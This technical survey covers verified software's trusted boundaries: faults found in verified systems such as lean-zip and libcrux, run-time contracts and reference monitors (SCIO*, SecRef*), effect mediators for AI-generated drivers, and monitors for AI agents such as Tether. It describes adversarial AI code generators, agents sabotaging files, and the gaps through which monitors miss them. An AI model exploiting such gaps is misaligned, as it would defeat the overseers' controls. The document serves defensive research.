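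The finding that faults gather at the interface also needs some caution. Fonseca and colleagues left the operating system, the hardware and the verifier's core out of their search, so they would have found few faults there in any case. The absence of protocol faults is more convincing, because they looked for those specifically. But three prototypes are a small sample, and none of their developers was trying to hide anything in the shim.

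### Testing what the proof assumes

Retesting the proved code would mostly be wasted effort, so Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that tests only the code and tools around it. The interface parts total a few hundred lines, and testers can work out what to check from the proof, because the shim must have every property the proof assumes it has.

Three small programs call Verdi's shim directly, with the proved code removed. They check that messages between servers and from clients arrive intact, and that the log of past requests survives a restart. A fuzzer intercepts the programs' calls to the operating system and imitates the worst behaviour that the system's rules permit. It duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns occasional errors. Together with time limits that catch hung servers, these tests detect ten of the eleven shim faults, missing only the stack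 overflow.

To test a specification, PK disables pieces of the program at random and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require what the missing piece did. PK finds IronFleet's gap about repeated requests this way, taking an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. PK also gives the verifier programs that the verifier must reject, which exposes both the build tool that ignored crashes and the mismatched libraries.

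In total, PK detects 13 of the 16 faults. Fonseca and colleagues designed it after seeing these faults, so this figure doesn't show how many unknown faults it would find. Like random testing, it is meant to catch accidental mistakes and would probably miss a planted fault. Tests like these end when the program goes live, so they complement checks that enforce the assumptions while it runs.

### lean-zip, written and proved by AI

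The authors of those three systems were people. The AI translation of zlib into Lean, called lean-zip, allows a first look at the same question for software whose code and proofs both came from AI. For data *d* and compression level ℓ, its main theorem is

$$|d| < 2^{30} \text{ bytes} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

De Moura explains that the one-gigabyte limit bounds the "fuel" in the AI's proof, a counter that caps the number of steps so that Lean can check that the function will stop. The limit has nothing to do with compression. The AI chose one large enough to finish the proof. A person would probably have removed it, but with the limit in place, a caller with a larger file has no guarantee.

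*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes a weekend spent trying to break lean-zip. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, made 105,823,818 test runs and hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults, one in lean-zip's archive parser and one in Lean itself. Both lie outside what the proofs cover and are triggered by a false number in a file.

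A ZIP archive's header gives the size of each compressed file. lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorems cover, tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

The second fault is in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, but it calculates the sum in 64 bits, so numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If the header gives the largest possible size, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

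$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23 \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads as much of the file as it can into that space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean up to the time of the post. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so no proof about lean-zip could have ruled out the fault. The worry for a split program is that an unproved parser can pass a bad number to a trusted library and damage memory that the core also uses.

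The absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code is good news, but the theorem probably deserves less credit than it seems to. It covers only data that `compress` produced, which excludes an attacker's files and most of a fuzzer's. The Lean language more likely protected the decompressor against malformed files, since, like many ordinary languages, it prevents a program from reading past the end of an array. These tools, like Fang and Xiong's fuzzer, would also have missed incorrect output. The evidence is also limited to one program and one weekend, with an AI author that had no reason to plant anything.

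### The same tests on proved and unproved compilers

A study of C compilers offers a fairer comparison, because it used the same tool to test verified and unverified compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They used it to test compilers for three years and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others into wrong machine code.

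Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves a program's meaning. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11, which the lean-zip post attributes to CompCert's front end, the then-unverified part that reads the source code. Csmith found bugs in the optimising middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong code from CompCert's development version, a result no other compiler matched, according to a passage from the Csmith paper reprinted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

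Later versions of CompCert still crashed. In a reply under the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, a commenter who is evidently one of CompCert's developers credits Csmith with finding cases in which the compiler's back end stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows this because it covers only the programs that CompCert succeeds in compiling. As with Verdi's stack overflow, the proof guarantees that any output is correct, but not that the software will produce output.

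### Proofs that nobody ran

In 2026 a dispute broke out over libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified cryptographic libraries developed by the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in them. Nine are in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some data. The other four are in the specifications and proofs.

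Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains one of these four in enough detail to check by hand. A step in the encryption standard ML-KEM takes a *d*-bit number *x*, multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division correctly, one adds half the divisor first:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

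The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That number is right for the neighbouring function, which divides by 3329, and somebody had apparently copied it from there. With *x* = 0 and *d* = 4, the specification gave 104, but the answer should be 0.

The running code used the right formula, so it contradicted its own specification and a real proof attempt would have failed. Nobody saw a failure because the build settings made the verifier accept that module without checking it. Another theorem wrongly stated that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit. The error went undetected because the build skipped slow proofs by default and, according to Symbolic Software, no automatic run switched them on. The project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

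Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's firm and is openly hostile to Cryspen, so its account of the company's motives deserves some scepticism, but its arithmetic doesn't depend on motives. Cryspen's chief research scientist had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code. That could still be true of the code that runs, since Symbolic Software agrees that this code was correct where the two specifications were wrong. But a proof that nobody ran can't have been evidence that the code was correct. An operator's gate should run every proof itself, with nothing skipped, and ignore any status the generator reports.

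Bhargavan also reports faults over a longer period in an older library, HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect the generated code to each platform. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code. This is the developer's own account and lacks exact counts, but it covers production software and agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found in prototypes.

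### Faults that fuzzers don't notice

Much of this evidence comes from fuzzing, which works best when a fault makes the program crash. Anthropic measured how much this limitation matters using 21 known logic bugs, which make a program break one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports Claude Mythos 5's results with four methods, first when it had only the source code and then when it was also given the broken rule.

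| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (analysing many inputs at once by algebra) | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, so the figures may overstate their ability. The difference between the two columns is still large, and it favours testing at the boundary of a verified core. Testers have to guess the rules for an ordinary program, whereas a core's precondition already states what the surrounding code must do. A reviewer of the shell can therefore start from the right-hand column.

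Proof can also find faults that years of fuzzing missed. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on a project by Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem, Claude turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications. It then wrote about 180 million lines of proof that 239 entry points to those libraries don't crash under stated conditions. The work exposed hundreds of faults. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that tries millions of small files would never reach it.

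The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. However, they rely on a mathematical model of Linux and cover only single-threaded programs. If real Linux behaves differently from the model, a proved library could fail for the same reason Verdi did when `recv` returned half a request.

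## Protecting the core's assumptions from unverified code

Once the program is live, an operator needs a way to stop the shell from breaking the proof's assumptions on inputs that tests like those of Fonseca and colleagues did not cover.

Compilers for proof languages don't add run-time checks for a theorem's assumptions. The theorem about `withdraw` assumes that the amount isn't negative, but the compiled function accepts a withdrawal of −50 because the compiler discards the specification along with the proof. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) notes that even extraction tools that have been proved correct do this. The resulting balance is wrong but satisfies the precondition of the next call, so the theorem applies again from then on, starting from the wrong balance.

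The core's proof assumes that calls from the shell meet the core's preconditions, but the shell may break them. The proof also assumes that when the core calls a library in the shell, the library has done what it should by the time it returns.

### Conditions and contracts

A precondition such as `amount >= 0` or a postcondition such as `0 <= result <= balance` is attached to a function, while a refinement type puts a condition on a value. For example, the type `x:int{x >= 0}` contains the non-negative integers.

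The core can check a number as soon as it arrives. It can't check a function that way, because it would have to try every possible input. A higher-order contract wraps the function in checks that run whenever somebody calls it:

```
def guard(f):
    def g(x):
        if not x >= 0:      return ERROR   # precondition of f
        y = f(x)
        if not 0 <= y <= x: return ERROR   # postcondition of f
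        return y
    return g
```

Findler and Felleisen introduced this technique in 2002. When one side of the boundary is formally verified, half of the checks are unnecessary. If the core passes `f` to the shell, the proof already covers what `f` returns, so only the argument needs a check. If the shell passes `f` to the core, only the result needs a check.

### Checks inside the proved function

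A cautious programmer might add a line to `withdraw` that refuses negative amounts. This check gives less protection if the function has an ordinary precondition (`requires` in Dafny) that already rules them out. The verifier assumes the precondition holds throughout the function, so it treats the refusing branch as unreachable and doesn't examine it. It would also accept the function without the check.

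Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, propose another keyword, `recommends`:

```
method withdraw(balance, amount) returns (result)
  recommends balance >= 0 && amount >= 0
  ensures 0 <= result <= balance
{
  if balance < 0 || amount < 0 { throw PreconditionFailure(); }
  if amount <= balance { return balance - amount; }
  return balance;
}
```

Verified callers must still prove the condition, but the function's own proof can no longer assume it. If the condition is false, the function must throw the exception and change nothing. A proof gate would reject code that does anything else, including a version without the check. This works even if the generator is adversarial, as long as someone else wrote the `recommends` line.

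Cok and Leino considered having the compiler insert the checks automatically but decided against it. A function that passes its arguments directly to another checked function would cause them to be checked twice, and some conditions refer to values that exist only in the proof, so they can't be tested at run time. In their approach, the programmer writes the test and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. Their prototype is for Java, and they discuss Dafny only as a possible extension.

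If a failed check is treated as a bug in the calling code, the program can usually do little except shut down cleanly. This is a problem when the calling code may be hostile, because an attacker could then shut the service down at will.

### A proved server and an unproved handler

SCIO\*, the system that Andrici and colleagues built, lets the program carry on after a failed check. It works on programs in F\*, a proof language whose automatic solver does much of the proving. Their main example is a web server that passes each request to a handler, a function that decides what to send back. The server has a proof, while the handler may be any code, including hostile code. Simplified, the server does this for each client:

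```
req = get_request(client)
if handler(client, req, send) == ERROR:
    send_error(client, 400)
```

Here `send` is a function the server provides so the handler can respond, and 400 is the HTTP status code for a bad request.

The theorem is that every request gets a response. The trace lists every input and output event so far and whether the server or the handler caused each one. After each read from a client, the theorem requires the trace to eventually contain a write to the same client. If the handler reports an error, the server itself responds. If the handler reports success, the server does nothing more, so the proof has to assume that the handler has already responded.

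This assumption belongs to what Andrici and colleagues call the strong interface, the full set of conditions under which they proved the server correct. An arbitrary handler has only a weak interface. It takes a connection, a request and a function, and returns success or an error, with no conditions on any of them. Each of the strong interface's assumptions about the handler is easy to break:

| Assumption about the handler | A handler that breaks it | What SCIO\* adds |
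|---|---|---|
| It calls `send` only with a valid web response, and only if the request has had no response yet | Calls `send("hello")` | A contract around `send` |
| If it reports success, it has responded | Reports success immediately | A contract around the handler |
| It opens files only in one folder, reads and closes only files it opened, and writes only through `send` | Opens the password file | A reference monitor |

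### What the compiler adds

The compiler inserts the contracts. In effect, it replaces the handler with this function:

```
def wrapped_handler(client, req, send):
    def checked_send(response):
        if already_responded() or not valid(response): return ERROR
        return send(response)
    result = handler(client, req, checked_send)
    if not written_to(client): return ERROR
    return result
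```

If the handler reports success immediately, the last check finds that nothing has been written to the client and turns the success into an error. The server then follows its existing error branch and sends a 400, so the client still gets a response. If the handler calls `send("hello")`, the call returns an error and nothing reaches the client.

There is no check that `req` is a valid request, because the server's proof already guarantees that.

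### What the linker adds

Suppose the handler opens the password file, sends its contents over the network and then returns. A contract that checked the trace after the return would detect the violation, but the passwords would already have left the machine.

SCIO\* therefore uses a reference monitor, which checks each operation before it happens. The linker, which joins separately compiled pieces into one program, gives the handler a special input and output library. This library opens a file only if it is in the permitted folder, and reads or closes a file only if the handler opened it. It refuses all other operations, including direct writes to the network. A refused operation returns an error, and the handler can continue. The server keeps the ordinary operations, which record events without checking them.

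The monitor can't replace the contracts, because it checks only the handler's own operations. A handler that reports success without responding gives the monitor no operation to refuse. The monitor also wouldn't stop `send("hello")`, because the server performs that write for the handler.

Both mechanisms depend on what has already happened, but storing the whole trace would use more and more memory. The programmer can instead choose a smaller summary and prove that it always agrees with the trace. The web server's summary contains the files the handler has open, the connections that have received data, and whether the current request has had a response. Andrici and colleagues also built a logging library that needs to store only the most recent event.

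### What was proved about SCIO\*

Write *P* for a verified program, *P*↓ for its compiled version with the contracts, and *C* for unverified code. *C*[*P*↓] is the whole program after linking, including the monitor. The first theorem is about any property ψ of traces that the programmer has proved for *P* under the strong interface:

$$\text{for every } P \text{ and every } C:\quad \text{traces}(C[P{\downarrow}]) \subseteq \psi$$

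So the web server responds to every request, no matter which handler it is linked with. The theorem doesn't require the responses to be useful, so a handler that sends everyone the same wrong page is consistent with it.

A property of single traces can't express secrecy, because whether a secret leaks depends on what would have happened if the secret had been different. The second theorem covers such comparisons:

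$$\text{for every } C \text{ there is a } C' \text{ such that for every } P:\quad \text{traces}(C[P{\downarrow}]) = \text{traces}(C'[P])$$

Here *C*′ is code that satisfies the strong interface. Well-behaved code could already have done to the original program anything that hostile code can do to the compiled one, so compiling and linking give an attacker no extra power. This guarantee is called robust relational hyperproperty preservation, and research on guarantees of this kind is called secure compilation.

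The order of the quantifiers matters. *C*′ must work for every *P*, so it can't depend on a secret inside one of them. Take two servers, *P*₁ and *P*₂, that differ only in a stored password, and suppose that no well-behaved handler produces different traces with them. Then

$$\text{traces}(C[P_1{\downarrow}]) = \text{traces}(C'[P_1]) = \text{traces}(C'[P_2]) = \text{traces}(C[P_2{\downarrow}])$$

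so a hostile handler can't make the two behave differently either. A handler may still learn something from failed checks, such as whether the server has already responded. Andrici and colleagues accept this leak because a server that crashed at every failed check would be useless. The theorem allows for it by letting *C*′ use the same checks.

If the unverified code starts the program and calls the verified code as a library, the first theorem guarantees only that the whole program obeys the monitor's policy. This is the more relevant case for a split program, because the shell usually starts first and calls the core. A bank could then be sure that the shell opens no forbidden files, but not that every customer gets a response. The second theorem holds in both arrangements.

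### What the theorems don't cover

SCIO\* requires no proof of the handler, but the handler must be written in a subset of F\*, whose type system allows input and output only through the monitored library. Programs can have no other effects, such as shared memory or exceptions, and they must terminate. A real handler could break the server's guarantee by looping forever, and no contract would detect this because the handler would never return. An operator would need to add a time limit.

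The proofs also don't cover the code that runs. F\*'s standard extraction tool translates both parts into the language OCaml, and nobody has proved that this translation preserves the guarantees. When Andrici and colleagues ran the OCaml version, the checks blocked several attacks by hostile handlers, and a harmless handler served files to a real browser.

In *Misquoted No More*, Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026) prove part of the missing path. Their tool, SEIO\*, translates simple F\* programs into a small formal language, with a machine-checked proof of the same no-extra-power guarantee. (Claude wrote about 80 of the development's more than 900 definitions.) The stages from that language to OCaml are still unproved, and nobody has yet connected SEIO\* to SCIO\*.

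One example is a wrapper around an untrusted AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent edit it, reads it again and reports success only if a checking function accepts the new contents. The theorem holds for any agent but covers only that file. Because the wrapper has no monitor, the agent could also change other files and the wrapper would still report success.

### Memory that both sides can change

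Unverified code can also break the core's assumptions by changing its data. A reference is a handle to a memory cell, and anyone who holds one can change the cell. Andrici, Ahman and colleagues (2025), in *SecRef*, show how hard it is to keep track of who holds what:

```
secret = cell(42)
r = cell(cell(0))          # r points to a cell containing 0
callback = library(r)
r.set(cell(1))             # r now points to a new cell
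callback()
```

A hostile library can keep `r`. When the program later calls `callback`, the library follows `r` to the new cell and overwrites the 1 with 0, although the program never passed that cell to the library. By passing one reference, the program has shared three cells. It can't revoke access to any of them, because the library may have stored references to them.

A verifier that can't determine which cells a call may change has to assume that the call may change all of them. It then can't prove that `secret` is still 42.

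SecRef\* solves this by labelling references. A new reference is private. The programmer may mark it shareable, which is permanent, and only shareable references may cross to unverified code. A shareable cell may contain references only to other shareable cells, so the line that repoints `r` fails verification unless the programmer first marks the new cell as shareable. A call into unverified code therefore leaves every private cell unchanged, including `secret`. The labels exist only in the proof and add no run-time overhead. By contrast, an earlier method for C programs hashes the memory that a call should not change, before and after the call, to detect changes.

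The contents of shareable cells need run-time checks. One example is an automatic grader that gives a student's program a linked list to sort. The grade sits in a private cell that the student's code can't access. When that code returns, a contract checks that the list is sorted, has no loops and contains the same values as before, so the contract must also read the list before the call. Checking on return is early enough here, because a badly sorted list does no damage until somebody uses it.

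A third label, encapsulated, is for cells that unverified code can change only by calling a verified function. For example, a random-number generator can keep a counter in such a cell. Other code may call the generator any number of times, but the counter can only go up.

The largest example is a scheduler, which decides which of several threads runs next. The threads are unverified and share one cell, while the scheduler keeps its records in a private cell. Andrici and colleagues proved that the history of which threads have run always satisfies a fairness condition, whatever the threads do to the shared cell. Each thread runs until it hands back control. As with SCIO\*, the proof excludes threads that never hand back control.

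In the payment service, the table of balances could be an encapsulated cell that only `transfer` changes. But SecRef\* assumes that unverified code can't forge references. That assumption is reasonable in a memory-safe language, but it fails if a bug like the one in Lean's runtime lets a bad file header overwrite memory. SecRef\* also covers only memory, and a real shell needs input and output covered too. SCIO\* covers input and output but not memory, and Andrici and colleagues describe combining the two as an open question.

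### Assumptions that no check can settle

SCIO\* compiles a program only if every assumption about the unverified code has a check or a monitor policy, with a proof that these are sufficient, so a missing check stops the build instead of going unnoticed. But some assumptions cannot be adequately checked.

Some assumptions cover infinitely many cases. Suppose the core sorts payments using a comparison function from the shell, and the proof assumes that if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. A contract can check the function's results during one sort, but it can't establish that the function will always satisfy this assumption.

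Other assumptions concern what happens between checks. For example, the random-number counter may only go up, so SecRef\* forbids sharing it with unverified code, which could lower the counter and raise it again before the next check.

The most common assumptions that software cannot check are about the outside world. No check in the payment service can establish that a balance is Ann's real one, or that data on the disk will still be there tomorrow.

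Sometimes the programmer can remove the assumption instead of checking it. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) does this for programs that hold money on a blockchain and call code written by strangers. Its proofs allow for an outside call that fails, or that calls back into the contract any number of times. Suppose a bank contract must always hold at least the sum of its customers' balances. If it paid a customer before reducing that customer's balance, it would hold too little money when the customer's code could call back, so the proof would fail. The programmer would have to reduce the balance first.

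The payment service avoids this problem because `transfer` never calls out, so it needs only checks on its arguments.

### What the checks cost

Checking that an amount isn't negative takes one comparison. But `transfer` also assumes that every balance in the table is at least 0, and checking this for a million accounts would take a million comparisons per payment. The operator can avoid most of these comparisons by rearranging the program. If the core keeps the table in memory that the shell can't change, the proof guarantees that balances stay at least 0, so the core only has to check them when the table is first loaded. Alternatively, `transfer` could receive only the two balances involved. If the shell loads them from a database each time, the core has to check them each time.

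Checks can also make a service refuse legitimate requests, because a run-time test is sometimes stricter than the condition it is meant to enforce. SCIO\* requires a proof that passing the test implies the condition, but not the reverse. Even an adversarial generator could therefore write the tests without weakening the guarantee, though its tests could reject every request.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean today

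Programmers in the more widely used verification languages have to add most boundary checks themselves. Dafny has an `expect` statement, which tests a condition at run time and lets the verifier assume it from then on, but nothing forces programmers to use it where the shell calls the core. To connect Dafny to code in another language, programmers declare outside functions and their specifications, which the verifier accepts without proof. According to an older Dafny manual, they must also write the connecting code by hand.

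Other Dafny tools address parts of the problem. *A toolkit for automated testing of Dafny* describes a tool that turns postconditions into run-time checks, but only within generated tests. Those tests executed 79% of the statements in Dafny's utility library and 62% of those in the Dafny part of an Amazon encryption library. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents a compiler, proven correct for part of the language, whose output another verified compiler translates to machine code. This would greatly reduce the trusted computing base, but it wouldn't protect a compiled function from a caller that breaks its precondition.

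Verus also removes preconditions before the Rust code runs. But Rust's ownership rules prevent safe code from changing memory it isn't permitted to change, which gives some of the protection that labels provide in SecRef\*.

Lean can do more if the shell is written in Lean too. A function can require a proof of its precondition as an extra argument, and the usual way for a caller to get one at run time is to test the condition:

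```
if h : 0 ≤ balance ∧ 0 ≤ amount
then withdraw balance amount h
else refuse
```

If the caller leaves out the test, it has no `h` to pass and the program doesn't compile. A hostile author could fake `h` with an extra axiom, so the gate's check on axioms would have to cover the shell too. Code in other languages can skip the test, because the compiled function no longer takes a proof as an argument.

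Until the tools improve, an operator can restrict the shell to calling functions without preconditions. Each of these wrapper functions checks its arguments, rejects bad ones and passes good ones to the inner function. The wrapper's theorem holds for all integers, not only the non-negative ones, and an automatic scan can reject any exposed function that has a `requires` line.

Even a proof that covers all integers assumes that the input is an integer, and a Python caller can pass text instead. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a system that compiles a verified Dafny program to Python and uses it to control an AI agent's actions. Its trusted base still includes the connecting code and the parser that turns the model's output into typed actions. A hostile shell in the same Python process could also import the inner functions directly, or open a network connection without calling the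 core.

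## Checking the shell's effects before they happen

Checks at the boundary protect the core from the shell, but they don't stop a hostile shell from doing harm on its own. If the shell can send payment instructions to a bank, it can send instructions the core never approved. A reference monitor like SCIO\*'s can confine a program to one folder, but it can't check whether the program opened the right file in that folder.

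*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which generated code can only propose effects. Only a mediator, a fixed component written by people, can perform them. It compares each proposal with a specification and performs the effect only if the specification would have produced it.

### The argument against relying on proof

The paper's example is a device driver, the code an operating system uses to control hardware such as a disk. People maintain a specification, and an AI model uses it to write a new driver for each machine and workload. When something goes wrong, the operator replaces the driver instead of repairing it.

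If a program's effects can be undone and its author is honest, the operator can run the program, look at the result and ask for new code if the result is wrong. But nobody can undo a disk write that destroyed the only copy of some data, so checking afterwards is too late. Testing beforehand would probably miss a planted fault. That leaves proving the driver correct before it runs, as in proof-carrying code. Hu and colleagues answer that a proof gives safety only under four assumptions:

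- The generator supplies a checkable proof for every new version of the driver.
- The mathematical model of the machine is complete and accurate.
- The tools that turn the proved text into machine code preserve its meaning.
- The code that runs is the code that the proof is about.

If any of these is false, they write, "the proof fails silently" and the harmful effect happens anyway. They conclude that the operator should take away the generated code's power to act, so that safety no longer depends on the code being correct.

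Some of the assumptions are shakier than others. A proof gate refuses any driver that arrives without a proof, so a missing proof is noticed and only causes a delay. Ensuring that the proved code is the code that runs is ordinary engineering, and the operator has to do the same for the mediator. The other two assumptions are more serious, as Verdi's network crashes and Crane's 64-bit integers illustrate. Hardware is probably harder to model than a network connection.

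Hu and colleagues accept that a system proved correct down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator. They also don't claim that a mediator leaves less code to trust, since its records, rules and rule compiler must be trusted too. Its advantage is that it enforces the same specification on every version of the driver, whereas a proof covers only one version. This advantage shrinks as proofs get cheaper, but the proofs that cost about a dollar were for competition problems, and a driver is much harder.

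### A write to the wrong block

A disk stores data in numbered blocks. Suppose the operating system sends a request to write eight blocks of data from memory buffer B to the disk, starting at block 100. The mediator saves a copy of the request and passes it to the driver.

The driver first observes the parts of the mediator's records that the specification lets it see, such as which slots in the disk's command queue are free. It also receives an unforgeable token that identifies the request and the version of the records the driver saw. The token expires after a time.

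The driver then proposes a command. A hostile or faulty driver might propose writing the eight blocks from B to the disk starting at block 200, which would destroy whatever is stored there. The mediator validates the proposal, roughly like this:

```
def validate(request, proposal, state):
    if not still_valid(proposal.token, request, state): return REJECT
    if proposal.op     != request.op:                   return REJECT
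    if proposal.block  != request.block:                return REJECT
    if proposal.length != request.length:               return REJECT
    if proposal.source != request.source:               return REJECT
    if proposal.slot not in state.free_slots:           return REJECT
    return ACCEPT
```

Since 200 is not 100, the mediator rejects the proposal before anything reaches the disk. The driver can choose only the queue slot, and it must choose an unoccupied one.

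Other defences would miss this write. The hardware that limits which memory a device can use would allow it, because B is the right buffer and that hardware has no access to block numbers. A monitor that checks only whether a command is legal would also allow it, since 200 is a legal block.

If a proposal passes, the mediator commits it by performing the write itself and reading the result from the disk. The specification lists three possible results (success, a device error and a partial write) and what the mediator should record after each, so the mediator never needs the driver to report the result.

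The mediator validates and commits one proposal at a time. Validation uses up the token, so unless the machine crashes, a driver can't turn one request into two writes by resending the proposal. The version recorded in the token would also stop Ann from spending her 100 twice.

This works only if the driver has no other way to reach the disk. Hu and colleagues therefore give the driver no access to the device's controls or the rest of the operating system, and it can't make the disk read or write memory.

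### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is called committed-trace safety. Let *E* be the sequence of effects that the mediator has performed so far, and let *S* be the set of sequences that the specification allows. Then

$$E \text{ is a prefix of some } s \in S$$

where a prefix is the beginning of a sequence, possibly an empty one. A driver that never proposes anything therefore satisfies the guarantee, which doesn't cover availability. A hostile driver can also keep choosing the worst option that the specification permits.

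Timing isn't covered either, so a driver with access to a secret could reveal it through how long it waits before each proposal. Errors in the specification also aren't covered, because the mediator enforces the specification as written. If the specification didn't fix the block number, the mediator would allow the write to block 200.

A gate that must decide before an irreversible action, and must never interfere with a program that obeys the rules, can enforce only rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not such a rule. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a program that would have confirmed. An operator can instead require the confirmation before the payment,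 which a gate can enforce.

### Six conditions for mediation

A mediator must be able to interpret the requests it receives. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this and contrast commands to a disk with the raw block writes that a file system produces. For example, creating one directory can change several blocks.

| Condition | What the mediator needs | A disk command | What failure looks like |
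|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | To tell from one effect which operation it belongs to | The command names its operation | A write to a directory block could be creating, deleting or renaming a directory, or corrupting it |
| Observable inputs | To see everything the rule depends on | The mediator holds the request and the buffer permissions | Permission to create a directory depends on who asked, and block writes don't carry that |
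| Correlatability | To group effects by operation and put them in order | One proposal is one operation | Writes from simultaneous operations are mixed together without labels |
| Completeness | Every visible change to pass through it | The disk can use only approved memory | The driver changes shared memory before proposing anything |
| Enumerable outcomes | A closed list of possible results | Success, error or partial write | The mediator must guess what an unlisted result means |
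| Explicit durability | A separate command for making data survive a crash | A flush that the disk confirms | The mediator must work out from the order of writes what would survive |

Whether a design meets the first three conditions depends on the level at which the mediator sits. A mediator that checks block writes fails them because the file system has already discarded the information it needs. To recover that information, the mediator would have to reimplement much of the file system, which would make it about as complicated as the code it was supposed to check. A design can meet or miss the last three conditions at any level, depending on the engineering.

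The mediator should therefore work at the level where the specification defines its operations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly observes that, for AI agents, the place of enforcement determines which operations are visible and which effects can be blocked. In the payment service, the mediator should receive "pay 80 from Ann to Ben" rather than encrypted bytes bound for the bank.

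Mediation can require keeping a lot of state, even at the right level. A mediator for a disk driver needs only small records of queue slots and buffers, but one for a file system would have to keep the whole directory tree and a fingerprint of every file's contents.

### Who supplies the request

The mediator catches the write to block 200 because the request for block 100 came from the operating system, which the generator didn't write. Most AI-written applications have no such independent source of requests. In the payment service, a request passes through the web page and the login code, both in the shell, so a hostile generator can alter it on the way. The mediator then finds that the fraudulent proposal matches the fraudulent request.

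The operator can fix this by sending the request to the mediator through code that the generator didn't write. For example, a small confirmation screen on the customer's phone could display and sign the amount and recipient, and the mediator could refuse any payment without a matching signature. This adds the screen to the trusted computing base, but the screen is much smaller than the whole web page.

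### Systems that already check effects

Hu and colleagues have not built their mediator, and their position paper includes no measurements or machine-checked proof. They leave open how large the mediator would be, how much delay its one-at-a-time commits would add, and how often proposals would be out of date. They also call it a "fair doubt" whether drivers are simple enough for the idea to be worthwhile. In 2008, Williams and colleagues built a forerunner, a monitor for untrusted drivers, but it checked whether a driver's actions were safe for the machine and did not compare them with a request.

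Several newer systems apply similar ideas to AI agents. The one nearest to checking arbitrary generated code is Tether, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe. It runs each command or script on a disposable layer over the file system, records the operations that the program asks the operating system to perform, and holds back its network requests. A policy written in Lean then judges the effects, and Tether makes them real only if the policy allows them all. (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that instead predicts what a tool call would do, so its verdict depends on an accurate model of the tool.)

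Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's server inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report file, Tether marks the report as sensitive and then blocks an upload command identical to one it allowed a minute earlier.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. Among the sessions within its scope, Tether blocked all 344 harmful ones and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an AI model reviews commands before they run, caught 91.6% of the same harmful sessions and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones with its default rules.

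The perfect score depends heavily on which sessions count as within scope. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as requiring somebody to understand the content, which no formal monitor can do. In one such case, an agent sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block or refer to a person but can't analyse. The policy's designers also refined it on benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

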